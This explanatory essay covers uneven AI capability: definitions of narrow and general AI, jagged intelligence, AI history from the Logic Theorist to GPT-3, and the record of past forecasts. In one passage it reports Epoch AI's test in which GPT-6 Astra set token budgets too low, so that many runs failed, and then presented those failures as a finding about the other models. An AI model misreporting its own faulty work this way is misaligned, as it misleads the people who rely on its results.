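# Uneven progress in AI, and whether narrow successes add up to general capability

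## What narrow, general and uneven mean

Artificial intelligence has advanced unevenly since research on it began in the 1950s. Programs beat the best human chess players long before any program could hold a sensible conversation, and success at one task often gave researchers little idea of which task would come next. The leading systems of late 2026 can do a far wider range of tasks than those chess programs, but they are still uneven. Researchers disagree about whether their many separate successes amount to one broad ability.

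Two events in November 2026 illustrate the problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, Hong tested six models, including a new public version of Claude, on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2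 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

The contrast is not clean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude and steered the project towards a promising approach himself, so the proof is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. But a similar contrast appears within a single model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and it too fell short of the employee standard when Epoch gave it office work.

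### Two senses of "narrow"

People who call AI narrow may mean that a system built for one task cannot do others. A chess program takes in a board position and puts out a move, so it has no way to receive a legal question, let alone answer one. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, but it has the same limit. For systems like these, the claim follows almost directly from how they are built, and hardly anyone disputes it.

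They may instead mean that a general-purpose model, one trained model that people use for many kinds of task, is much better in some domains than in others. A large language model such as Claude will respond to a legal question, a chess position or a draft poem, so it fails by giving poor responses. The size of these differences has to be measured, and it can change with the next release.

Writers often conflate these claims, but evidence for one gives little support to the other. A chess program's inability to translate French is no reason to think a language model good at mathematics must be bad at contracts. The thesis that narrow successes do not add up can simply mean that a collection of separate narrow systems is not one broad system. A more interesting version is that the skills inside a general-purpose model may themselves be a collection of this kind, with separate training behind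 each. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests made of unfamiliar puzzles, holds a view like this. In a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express, he denied that AI has general intelligence and said, "What it has is a lot of different skills."

A language model also starts out by training on a single task, predicting the next word in a text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that this task is special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. In his view, mastering language makes an open-ended set of other abilities possible. If he is right, what a system can do after training is a better test of whether it is narrow or general than the number of tasks it was trained on.

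### How developers make a current model

A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. The result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion. In the first training stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text with the next word missing and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, uses the example of a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he deserved. If "deserved" is the missing word, the network should give it a high probability and "grapes" almost none. A separate program works out which parameters to change, and by how much, to make the actual next word more probable. This process repeats over an enormous quantity of web pages,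 books and transcripts.

This produces a network that is good at continuing text. To get one that answers questions and follows instructions, developers train it further on example responses and on people's judgements of which answers are better. That was the standard recipe until 2025, when laboratories added another major stage, according to *2025 LLM Year in Review* by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. The new stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer or writes code that must pass a set of tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy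 writes that models trained this way learn on their own to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies.

This stage is one possible source of unevenness. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can less easily judge whether a chart is clear or a business plan is wise. In a part of the review reproduced by hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy explains that models "spike" in capability near the domains that allow automatic checking. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of automatic checking is hard to separate from other differences between domains. For example, the internet holds far more code than records of how experienced managers handle difficult meetings, and laboratories have put a lot of deliberate effort into code.

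Every stage uses compute, the calculation that goes into training or running a model. More compute lets developers train a larger network on more text, or let a finished model work longer on each problem. A rise in performance may therefore come from a better method or simply from more compute.

Researchers mostly track AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare models. GSM8K has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems that run from undergraduate to research level. It is hard to infer from a score how a model will do on other problems, because the benchmark items may be in distribution, which means similar to the model's training data. Some may even have been in that data. The Yale Review essay gives the case of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which did very well on programming questions published before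 its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a high score in distribution is still weak evidence about problems that are out of distribution, unlike anything in the training data.

Transfer is an improvement in one domain caused by training in another. A model that is good at both algebra and contract law does not necessarily show transfer, because it may have been trained heavily in both. To demonstrate transfer, an experimenter has to train a model on algebra but not on law, then test whether its performance on law improves. Much of the disagreement about whether narrow successes add up to general capability is about how often this happens. If transfer is strong, progress in mathematics and code should improve other abilities too, but if it is weak, developers will have to work through the domains more or less one by one.

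### Three senses of "general"

"General" is ambiguous too. Its plainest sense is breadth, meaning that one system has many skills. A system can be broad without performing at a high level. Musser notes that the first large language models were general though barely articulate. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig used "general" in this sense when they argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived, since the language models of the time did things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

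Other researchers mean quick learning by "general", the ability to pick up a new skill from little experience. Chollet defines intelligence in roughly these terms. Joscha Bach, another of the researchers in Musser's article, complains that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. Breadth and quick learning can each exist without the other. A small child knows little but learns fast, while a system could conceivably have ten thousand skills and still need a new round of training to acquire the next.

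Economists and employers tend to care about a third thing, the ability to do whole jobs. The economist Alex Imas says in the story The Indian Express carried that most jobs are bundles of tasks. A machine may take over some of those tasks and leave the others. For example, pocket calculators could add better than any accountant, but they did not replace accountants.

Definitions of AGI combine these senses differently. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, "almost" meets this standard. He also notes that the definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. People who use different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree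 about whether it is AGI.

An incident from Epoch AI's October 2026 tests shows how a system can have breadth but lack whole-job ability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own faulty set-up had caused them.

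The model failed to check its own earlier step when the results looked odd, and this spoiled one of the experiment's main conclusions. The mistake doesn't point to a missing technical skill, since this model has the record score in mathematics and raising a limit is trivial. Whole jobs are full of steps that depend on earlier ones. If a worker gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, all ten come out right only about 60% of the time. People make such errors too, but a competent employee usually catches them, and a new one learns over some months which results to distrust. Part of what looks like a lack of whole-job ability may therefore be a lack of quick learning.

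### Jagged intelligence

The usual name for the unevenness of general-purpose models, "jagged intelligence", comes from a post by Karpathy on X on 25 July 2024. He used it to describe how the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems and yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. A 2023 paper co-written by Mollick had already described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside AI's reach and others, seemingly just as hard, outside it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Mollick pointed to this paper in a reply to the post, and that Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

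The early examples of jaggedness are out of date. In late 2025, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They said to walk. A year later, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors, which made it harder to describe. He now found it in taste and judgement. When he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course, it first built a website that was accurate but joyless, and it did not identify the problem until he complained. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants. These are two heavy users' impressions, not measurements, but they agree with what Epoch found.

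People are uneven too, and many good novelists cannot do calculus. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges a model's unevenness against the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and proposes an index to measure the difference. It uses groups of people as the baseline because no individual is equally good at everything. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones. It also counts as smooth if it beats people by the same margin at every task, measured relative to the normal spread of human scores. Jaggedness therefore doesn't measure how capable a model is. The result also depends on which people are chosen for comparison, because a model may far outperform the average adult in law but do worse than the average lawyer.

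The human pattern is a useful yardstick partly because people rely on it when they judge one another. Karpathy wrote that in the human brain, unlike in language models, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. An employer who hires on examination results depends on that correlation, since the examination covers very little of the job. Whether a model's examination results support the same inference is an open question. The Yale Review essay adds that examinations for people are designed for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet.

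Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. The historical record and old forecasts show whether anyone could predict from one success what would come next. Theoretical arguments can establish what would have to be true for skills to add up, but not that it is true. Measurements of compute and data relate performance to the resources used. Training experiments can isolate transfer. Statistics on benchmark scores show which abilities rise together, but they don't show why. Unfamiliar problems test quick learning, and comparisons between domains and between systems measure unevenness. Observing real work comes closest to testing whole jobs.

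## The historical record from 1956 to 2020

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) that researchers mostly take on one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements. He thought one could write the field's whole history as a map of the tasks that programs had mastered. Such a map would not show whether mastering one task helped with the next.

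When success on one task helps with another, the system itself, the method or only the tools may carry over. A system carries over if the finished program can do the new task with little or no change. A method carries over if researchers can use it to build a new program. Tools are more basic resources such as programming languages, computers and datasets. The distinction matters for generality because a general method can still produce narrow systems. If a method works for every board game, researchers can use it to build ten programs that each play only one game.

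### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, according to the National Academies Press tribute *Allen Newell*, and wrote it with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation. Newell and Simon's paper on the program, *The Logic Theory Machine*, dates from July 1956, the same summer as the Dartmouth workshop where the field took its name. The program searched for proofs in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". It eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

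To write it, the three men invented a programming language for handling lists of symbols. John McCarthy borrowed the idea for Lisp, which he designed in 1958 and which AI researchers used for decades.

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes the General Problem Solver (GPS), begun in 1957 as an attempt to separate problem solving from logic. GPS worked by comparing its current state with its goal. In one run, which Newell (1963) traces in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, it started from the formula "R and (if not P then Q)" and had to reach "(Q or P) and R". It found differences between the two formulas, such as the order of the parts, picked one, and looked in a table for rules that affect differences of that kind. If a rule didn't yet fit the formula, GPS set a smaller goal of making it fit and applied the same procedure to that goal.

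The core of the 1963 version took up about 4,700 words of computer memory (a word is a machine's unit of storage) and contained nothing about any particular task. Logic required another 2,100 words, while a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river required another 900. The shared core therefore made up more than 80% of the program for the river puzzle, excluding the programming language and the routines for input and output.

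This very early system did carry over to new kinds of problems. But the word counts overstate how general it was, because people did what is often the hardest part of the work. For each new kind of problem, a programmer had to decide what the objects were, list the permitted moves, name the differences that mattered, and connect those differences to moves in the table. The river crossings did not fit the format that worked for logical rules, so they needed their own routine.

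Ernst and Newell (1967) addressed the difficulty in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. By 1969 they had extended GPS to eleven kinds of problem, including symbolic integration and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. All eleven have exact moves and a definite goal, unlike most problems outside puzzles and mathematics. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts that Newell spent much of his later career working on the inflexibility of these early programs. He was still working on it in the 1980s with a system named Soar.

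### Machine translation and the blocks world

Machine translation also seemed to succeed early. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. US agencies funded another decade of work and then asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. The committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive, and that there was no shortage of human translators. Most American funding for machine translation ended soon afterwards. The immediate cause was the report's comparison of cost and quality, although the committee still recommended research on computational linguistics.

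Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, gave a deeper reason for the failure of machine translation. Winograd (1971) wrote in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that every translation project had met the same obstacle, because the computer lacked knowledge of what the text was about. In his example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated revolution. The first "they" refers to the councilmen and the second to the women, and French has different words for a masculine and a feminine "they". Grammar doesn't determine which word is correct, so a translator has to know something about councilmen.

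Winograd's program SHRDLU held typed conversations about a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box. The program worked out what "it" referred to, moved the block on a screen and could later explain why it had made a move. It did this by turning sentences into small programs. "A red cube" became a search for an object that was a block, was red and had equal sides, while "pick up" became a procedure for grasping an object and raising the simulated hand.

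Winograd wrote that the language programs did not depend on any special subject matter and that people had already adapted them to other uses. Critics doubted that his treatment of meaning could go much further, and Wilks (1976) set out their case in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the A.I. Paradigm*. He argued that a procedure for grasping a block does nothing to explain the sentence "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train." He could find only one clearly ambiguous word in the system's vocabulary of about 175, although ambiguous words had defeated machine translation. Winograd's claim and the critics' are compatible. Much of the grammar could have moved to another subject, but somebody would have had to write the meanings again, and for ordinary English that work would never be finished.

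By the time the critics had settled on these objections, Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system based on entirely different principles. Wilks found this troubling because nobody had shown in print that SHRDLU was fundamentally wrong, and he attributed the change partly to fashion.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outside opinion on AI. His 1973 report was mostly damning, though SHRDLU was among the few things that impressed him. His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a small problem by trying combinations of moves soon fails on larger ones, because the number of combinations multiplies with every added element. This gave a specific reason why success on toy problems might not lead to programs that could solve realistic ones.

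Lighthill supported industrial automation and computer models of the brain, and kept his harshest criticism for the attempt to connect them through general-purpose robots. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, slightly overstates this by describing the report as a call for a virtual halt to AI research in Britain. But British funding did fall steeply. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder of AI, also cut back in the 1970s. Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, so the American cuts had a cause unrelated to Lighthill. Researchers later named such periods "AI winters". Shadbolt says funding took a decade to recover.

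### Expert systems

AI research regained its funding by turning from general systems to expert systems. An expert system does one kind of specialist work by applying if-then rules, which its builders write using knowledge collected from specialists. A medical rule might state that a patient with fewer than 2,500 white blood cells per microlitre has a low count, and the system then uses further rules to draw conclusions from that.

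Stanford University researchers built MYCIN, the best-known example, in the 1970s. It used about 500 rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose antibiotics. In a test published by Yu and colleagues in 1979, outside specialists judged treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of the five Stanford medical faculty members who took part.

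But MYCIN had no medical knowledge beyond its rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died of the diarrhoea, which any doctor knows to treat at once. This weakness is usually called brittleness. An expert system does well on cases its rules cover and fails badly on cases just outside them, without indicating that its rules no longer apply.

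MYCIN's rules about infections were useless for other diseases, but its method of reasoning could be reused. The Stanford group removed the medical knowledge and kept the reasoning program, which they named EMYCIN. They used this shell to build PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests with 55 new rules. No textbook contained these rules, so engineers had to work them out in long sessions with a lung specialist, and every new subject required the same labour. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected these experiments in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*.

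The great success in industry was R1, later renamed XCON. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers to order, each with about 90 components that had to fit together, and its engineers had tried and failed to write a conventional program to check the orders. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University succeeded with a production-system language, which is built around if-then rules. According to his account in *The Formative Years*, DEC had used the program regularly since January 1980. Newell had developed production systems as part of his long study of the human mind, a career surveyed in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). The General Problem Solver (GPS) therefore influenced the program used at a factory in New Hampshire through ideas and programming languages, but no part of GPS itself was used there.

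XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95 to 98%, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It was also expensive to maintain. DEC kept changing its products, and the rule base grew past 2,500 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that it had reached 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. Because the rules affected one another, each change could break something that had worked.

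Maintenance costs like these helped cause the next collapse, and so did changes in hardware. Many companies ran their expert systems on specialised computers designed for Lisp, and the market for these machines collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations became fast enough to do the same job. DARPA cut its AI spending again at about this time. Shadbolt lists inflated expectations as another cause. XCON did its job throughout, but customers had bought the technology expecting it to spread cheaply from one problem to the next, and it didn't.

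### Neural networks out of favour

Neural networks, the method behind today's systems, were marginal in AI research for most of this period. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network, in 1958. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added the results and gave a signal if the total passed a threshold. Training changed the weights in small steps until the signals were right.

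In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that a single layer of artificial neurons cannot compute some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with several layers can, but researchers had no generally accepted way to train them, and interest faded. Interest returned in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers from the error in a network's output to find how each weight should change. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described it in *Nature* in 1986. In the 1990s banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

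In the mid-1990s the field lost interest in neural networks again, and most machine-learning researchers turned to other methods that were easier to analyse and did at least as well on the small data sets of the time. Neural networks regained the lead only after 2012, when a network named AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, 54 years after the perceptron. Someone who judged methods by their results would have dismissed neural networks in 1975 and could reasonably have done so again in 2005.

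The method had to wait for more data and faster chips. Shadbolt stresses that AI researchers were short of data for the first half of the field's history, until the World Wide Web supplied billions of pages and images that nobody had collected for AI. Faster chips were also developed mostly for customers outside AI. Such tools have carried over more reliably than anything else, though they may be the least interesting thing to do so.

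### Deep Blue and Watson

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2. In May 1997 it won the rematch 3½–2½. Shadbolt gives its speed as 100 to 200 million positions a second. In a 2002 paper, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, attributed that speed to its 480 chips designed for chess. It scored positions with a formula of about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king.

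Deep Blue's chip for evaluating chess positions was of no use for anything else, and its evaluation formula was a collection of chess knowledge. The search algorithms and experience with parallel computers could be applied to other problems, but both were older than Deep Blue. After the 1996 game, Kasparov wrote that he could sense "a new kind of intelligence" across the table, and some commentators thought that general machine intelligence was close.

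Another game program of the 1990s, TD-Gammon, turned out to matter more, though hardly anyone could have known it then. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, wrote it as a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, and it came close to the level of the world's best players. The same approach did much less well on chess and Go, so many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a player to explore unusual positions. For about twenty years, that was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence.

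IBM's next famous machine, Watson, looked much less narrow than Deep Blue. It played *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues about almost any subject, many of them containing puns. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one in many different ways and pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the best one was high enough. In February 2011 it beat the show's two most successful champions, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600.

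IBM took Watson into medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors and shelved it in 2016 without using it on patients outside pilot tests. Shadbolt concludes that IBM ended up with assistants for routine tasks rather than anything like an accomplished physician. IBM sold most of the Watson Health business in 2022.

Watson's failure in medicine shows that a system can cover many subjects while performing only a narrow range of tasks. Every *Jeopardy!* clue requires the contestant to name one thing that fits a short description, and IBM's own researchers found that the answer was nearly always the title of a Wikipedia article. Medical records, by contrast, are long, contradictory and full of private abbreviations, and the best treatment for a particular patient may not be written down anywhere.

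### DeepMind's game players

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, made the method more general. In 2013 its researchers described a program that learned to play Atari video games, and Mnih and colleagues published a fuller account in *Nature* in 2015. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and it learned by trial and error which joystick movements led to more points. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for 49 games. The program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

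For each game, however, the researchers started again from a network with random weights and trained it for the equivalent of 38 days of play, so mastering Breakout gave a network no skill at Pong. Even within one game, a small change could defeat a trained network. When Kansky and colleagues moved the Breakout paddle slightly up the screen, the performance of a later DeepMind design that had learned the game collapsed (*Schema Networks*, 2017). In 2020, a successor named Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set, but it was still trained separately on each one.

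Progress in Go followed a similar course. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a network that suggested promising moves, a network that estimated who was winning, and a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Over the next four years, DeepMind developed versions that relied on progressively less human help.

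| System | Main paper | Games | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Go | The rules, some hand-designed features and about 30 million positions from human games |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | The rules |
| AlphaZero | 2018 | Chess, shogi and Go | The rules of each game |
| MuZero | 2020 | Chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari games | The legal moves in the current position, and the results of play |

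Learning through self-play, the idea behind TD-Gammon, turned out to work for Go and chess too, and programs played better even as they relied less on human help. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's number, because its network was much better at picking out the positions worth examining.

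Each trained player was still as narrow as Deep Blue. The copy of AlphaZero that played chess could not play shogi, a closely related Japanese game, and its chess training did not help it learn shogi faster. The method also worked only where there was a score or a clear winner, and a simulation in which the program could play millions of games without risk. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed a different design.

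### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, described GPT-3, a single trained network that could be used for many tasks without changing its weights. The researchers pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To give it a new task, they typed in a description and usually a few worked examples, and the network continued the text. Earlier language models such as Google's BERT, from 2018, had also been used for many tasks, but developers normally had to train them a little more for each one.

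GPT-3's results were very uneven. It answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test, more than some systems trained specifically for it. On analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, it scored 65%, against an average of 57% for applicants. It added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, but usually failed with five-digit numbers.

Two of GPT-3's language tests relate to the arguments over SHRDLU. The first was a set of puzzles named after Winograd and inspired by his sentences about the councilmen. GPT-3 got 89% of them right. Brown and colleagues warned that some of the puzzles had appeared in its training text, though removing those lowered the score only a little. In the second test, GPT-3 had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, which is the problem of ambiguity that Wilks had raised, and it did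 no better than guessing.

The main contrast with GPS, MYCIN and SHRDLU is that nobody had written a table of differences, a set of rules or a grammar for any of these tasks. But this breadth is not evidence of transfer, since the training text contained plenty of trivia, arithmetic and examination questions. Two years later, Shadbolt acknowledged that people could adapt GPT-3 to many tasks, but still concluded that AI systems were narrow and that general intelligence was unlikely soon. DeepMind's Gato, also from 2022, used a single network for games, robot control and conversation.

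### How much case histories can show

The cases don't quite fit a steady progression in which tools carried over to new problems first, then methods, and finally whole systems. GPS was a whole system that carried over in 1963, within its limits, and Watson disappointed people almost half a century later. There are also only about ten cases, too few to estimate how often a success leads to something more general.

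Historical examples of AI progress are not a fair sample, because historians pick them knowing how things turned out. A 1975 list of the main advances would have included SHRDLU and might well have left out the perceptron. TD-Gammon would have looked like a dead end in 2005. Projects that led nowhere leave fewer papers, and most appear in no history. The essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that the optimism around SHRDLU was not hopelessly naive. A program that could follow pronouns and explain its own actions did look like one that understood English, and its weaknesses are much easier to see now.

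Causes that changed together are also hard to separate in the historical record. AlphaGo's method was very different from Deep Blue's, but by Shadbolt's figures the hardware it used to beat Lee Sedol was also about a million times more powerful than Deep Blue's. No one ran AlphaGo's method on the computers of 1997, so any estimate of how much each change contributed is partly guesswork.

The meaning of "AI" has also shifted. Once a program can do something reliably, people tend to stop regarding it as intelligence, which is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Shadbolt notes that people no longer remark on speech recognition on a telephone, and that object-oriented programming, which is used throughout ordinary software, spread partly through work on expert systems. Kasparov sensed a new kind of intelligence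 in Deep Blue in 1996, but later wrote that it was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

Redefining "real" AI after a program succeeds is sometimes a fair correction. People had assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. But the habit also means that the list of what AI must still do to count as "real" will never be empty, however much programs improve. To find out whether successes are adding up to general capability, someone has to write the list before the results are in.

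## How well past forecasts of AI did

AI researchers have often publicly predicted what machines would do and by when. These forecasts are the best available record of what people expected before the results were known, and they show whether AI's advances are as unpredictable as people often claim. Forecasts about a particular task, such as beating the world chess champion, are easy to check, but forecasts of general ability are harder to score because the forecasters seldom explained what would count as success.

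### Simon, Good and Minsky

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were now machines that could think, learn and create. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, his partner on the Logic Theorist. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage.

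Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Their forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem is harder to date, because they didn't specify how important the theorem had to be or how much a human could help. The Riemann hypothesis is clearly important enough, but a mathematician steered the project that proved it. Simon also forecast more generally that machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but he gave no date beyond "a visible future".

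Muehlhauser (2016) traced this and other early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust current forecasts. One of the most quoted is Simon's statement in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage. That list softens the prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests, because people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still do well to leave the typing to him.

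I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, made several forecasts about advanced AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 for machines that would cause an explosive development in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. His definitions changed, but his central estimate was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

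In 1961, Marvin Minsky said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967, he wrote more confidently that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Minsky probably never made the prediction he is best known for. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. The article, by Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing" and described a Stanford robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky had an obvious reason to disown the remark, but the article is too unreliable to count as evidence against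 him. His 1967 prediction is better evidence because it appears in his own book, and it was wrong.

### How common the early optimism was

Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications gave no timetable. Sceptics may have had less reason to give one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that he expected nothing spectacular from artificial neural networks for a decade or two. He also thought that good machine translation would need some notion of what the text meant, eight years before Winograd made the same point with his example of the city councilmen. When Minsky offered to bet at a 1961 panel discussion that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait.

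The earliest known survey dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. Most did not share Minsky's timetable. But the survey came as confidence was fading, and the same people might have answered differently in 1962.

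Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI was at its peak from 1956 to 1973, and that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. He thinks a careful analyst in the 1960s would have ended up closer to Shannon's view than to Simon's, though he admits that he is judging with hindsight. Still, the record doesn't support the common story that the whole field expected thinking machines by 1980.

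### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

A few famous quotations are a poor sample of what people predicted. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of these and non-experts made 33. Armstrong turned each into a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

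The experts' dates for human-level AI were commonly fifty years apart, so most of them had to be badly wrong whatever happened. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted it 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

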